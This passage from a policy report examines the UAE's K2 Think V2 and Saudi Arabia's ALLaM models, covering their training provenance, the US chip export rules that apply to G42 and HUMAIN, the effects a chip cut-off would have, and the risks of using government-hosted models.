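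K2 Think V2 would satisfy South Korea's ban on foreign weights, but it was trained on another model's outputs, a practice whose status the Korean ministry left unclear. Backdoors are unlikely to spread through such outputs, and algebra leaves little room for political slant. Fine-tuning carries more risk because GPT-OSS also wrote answers to general conversation for that stage, so K2 may have picked up some of OpenAI's views on what to refuse.

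The technical report discloses all of this, which is more than most developers do. MBZUAI (2026) goes further in its launch statement and calls every stage "independently reproducible". *K2* (2026), from the European Open Source AI Index, which also rated Apertus, confirms much of the openness claim and links to the weights, training code and data. But the index's reviewers found only "some information" about the data, not the full description they look for, and they call the dataset licences "complicated". A ministry that wanted to retrain the model would need a lawyer to review those licences first.

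"Fully sovereign" therefore fairly describes who holds the weights and who ran the training, but it is misleading about who wrote the training text and does not apply to the hardware.

### Why the developers dropped Qwen

The timing makes it easy to suspect American pressure. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out that the UAE released a flagship model built on Qwen only months after announcing Stargate UAE, a huge computing cluster with American partners. Washington approved a large chip sale in November 2025, and K2-V2 appeared in December.

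No public evidence seems to connect these events. The November approval almost certainly came too late to prompt the change. K2-V2's training settings imply that it used about 3,200 chips, and at the speed the Swiss team achieved, training on that many would have taken more than two months. American officials could have raised the subject earlier, during the talks that led to a May 2025 agreement on AI, but nobody has reported that they did.

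Cheng and colleagues give technical reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made it a good test of their methods, and they wanted to learn how best to extend their "in-house foundation models". They already had one such model, an earlier one with 65 billion weights, trained from scratch and described in *LLM360 K2* (2025). Qwen seems to have been a stand-in until their next base model was ready.

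A team worried mainly about Chinese influence would probably not have used Qwen to generate so much of its training text, though security may have played some part.

### Falcon and ALLaM

The UAE had trained models from scratch before K2. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released the first Falcon models in 2023, including one with 180 billion weights that it trained on chips rented from Amazon. The earlier K2 model reused RefinedWeb, the dataset of web text that Falcon's developers had published.

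Saudi Arabia's main model, ALLaM, is harder to classify because whether it is home-made depends on the version. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body, started the project. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) describe adding Arabic to the vocabulary of an English model and continuing its pretraining on both languages, so that it learned Arabic without forgetting English. The versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights started from Meta's Llama 2, and a second 7-billion version started from random weights. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes these two groups.

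HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has since taken over ALLaM. In August 2025 it launched HUMAIN Chat, a public Arabic assistant that runs on a version of ALLaM with 34 billion weights. Businesses can also use ALLaM through watsonx, a platform from the American company IBM. HUMAIN does not appear to have published a training record for the 34-billion version comparable to K2's, so outsiders cannot check what went into it.

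### Who may receive the chips

On 19 November 2025 the US government authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department would monitor. The department did not publish the requirements in detail. HUMAIN said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 chips, so the approval covered about 6 per cent of its plan.

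The two countries' positions have since diverged. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive AI chips without a licence, under terms published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The terms exclude state-owned companies and the contractors and grant recipients of government agencies, unless the department approves them separately. They also cover transfers inside the country, so an approved company cannot simply pass its chips to an unapproved one.

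Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list. The university MBZUAI is not on it. If the Commerce Department regards MBZUAI as a grant recipient rather than a government agency, the developers of the UAE's "fully sovereign" model would need an American licence to buy their next chips.

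Even the approvals held by G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends them, and the rule requires both companies to become American by then or apply again. The department's explanation of the rule does not specify what becoming American would involve. Becoming American could secure G42's chip supply, but it would also make it easier for American courts to demand data that G42 holds for Emirati ministries, the problem that Germany's Delos is meant to avoid.

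According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. HUMAIN is still expanding, and in October it announced a plan with NVIDIA for around 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts of capacity. But The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, which leaves about 40 per cent for everyone else, including Saudi Arabia's own models.

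Both states also have to limit their dealings with China. Guidance from May 2026, summarised on Mondaq, confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced American chips even if it receives them in the UAE. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes a further rule, issued on 16 November and effective from mid-February 2027, that requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms. A Gulf data centre that rents machines to a Chinese company could then find it harder to get its next shipment.

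These published conditions concern who receives and uses the chips. They do not forbid a Gulf developer from downloading Qwen and running it on the chips.

The terms could still change. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal ties to Gulf leaders, resigned in November 2026. In *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Hancock (2026) reports that lawmakers were using the turmoil at the company to push for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to report their location in the version introduced in 2025. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's departure. In an earlier article, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) described the chip sales as part of the Trump administration's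 "Compute Diplomacy".

That is reassuring only while the governments remain on good terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July rule, saying the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A later Democratic administration could reverse a concession its party had opposed from the start.

### What a chip cut-off would stop

Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the American order in June. A ban on chip sales would take much longer to do harm. If the United States stopped shipments to Abu Dhabi, a copy of K2 Think V2 on a ministry's own servers would still work just as well the next day.

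The model would probably keep running for years without replacement chips. The suggested setup in its model card is eight chips. Suppose G42 had received all 35,000 of its approved chips, and one in ten failed each year without being replaced. After five years about 20,700 would still work, enough to run more than 2,500 copies of the model. Engineers could also use memory and network cards from dead machines to repair others.

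Training would not stop at once either. At the speed of the Apertus run, 35,000 chips could in theory train another model like K2-V2 in about a week. A run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take about a year and a half. Both would take less time on GB300 chips, which are faster than the chips used for Apertus in Switzerland, but the second would still take too long for a country trying to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a state with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

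Software is a less visible weakness. IFM trained K2-V2 with NVIDIA's software as well as its chips. Installed copies would keep working, but NVIDIA might not be allowed to supply a fix if someone found a security flaw in the chips' drivers. A ministry could reduce the danger by disconnecting the machines from the internet, but this would make the model less useful.

Because the effect is slower, a government has time to negotiate or look for another supplier. Anthropic's customers did not have that time in June. But a chip supplier is harder to replace than a model. The obvious alternative is China's Huawei, and a Gulf state that turned to Huawei would find it harder to regain American approvals.

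In the short term, the state could lose the most by being cut off from machines it does not control. IFM ran the public service for the first K2 Think on equipment from Cerebras, an American chip company. That equipment produced about 2,000 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on an ordinary cloud. Cerebras also took part in the launch of V2. If an American order forced Cerebras to withdraw, the public service might slow sharply or stop, although IFM would still have the weights.

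### Trusting a model from a Gulf government

K2 Think V2 is available through a website and phone apps. As with any hosted model, whoever runs the service can in principle read what people type. G42 launched K2 Think V2 with MBZUAI and Cerebras, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Nobody has shown that the government reads users' questions, but a foreign diplomat or an Emirati journalist would be unwise to type anything into the app that they want to keep from the UAE government.

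A ministry in Nairobi could avoid this problem by running K2 Think V2 on eight chips of its own. The model card showed only 1,008 downloads in a month, so few people seem to do this. HUMAIN Chat users don't have this option because HUMAIN runs the service.

Running the model privately does not remove any slant in its answers. The link Waight and colleagues found between weak press freedom and praise for governments may apply here too. Their comparison covered neither Gulf state, but both restrict the press severely, and much Arabic text comes from media under similar limits.

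MBZUAI reports a safety rate of about 98 per cent for V2 on truthfulness, which covers misinformation and deception, and says it also tested regional and cultural subjects. These summary scores do not show how the model describes the ruling families, political prisoners or the war in Yemen. V2 scored lowest, at 83 per cent, on privacy and physical safety, which MBZUAI itself rates as a "critical" risk. That result matters to any government office that handles personal files, whatever its view of Emirati politics.

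An outside tester could compare K2 Think V2's answers to political questions with those of Apertus. If K2 favoured the Emirati government, its published data might show where the bias came from, which could be GPT-OSS or Qwen rather than an Emirati source. With HUMAIN Chat, the tester could only compare the answers.

Citizens of the two states have the most at stake in checking these models for slant, but doing so is riskier for them. A Swiss critic who finds a slant in Apertus can publish the result without fear. Both Gulf states have imprisoned people for criticising the government online, so a Saudi engineer who found that ALLaM's answers concealed something about the royal family would have good reason to keep quiet. Foreign researchers will probably have to do most of the checking, and they can do it properly only for models whose weights and data are public.
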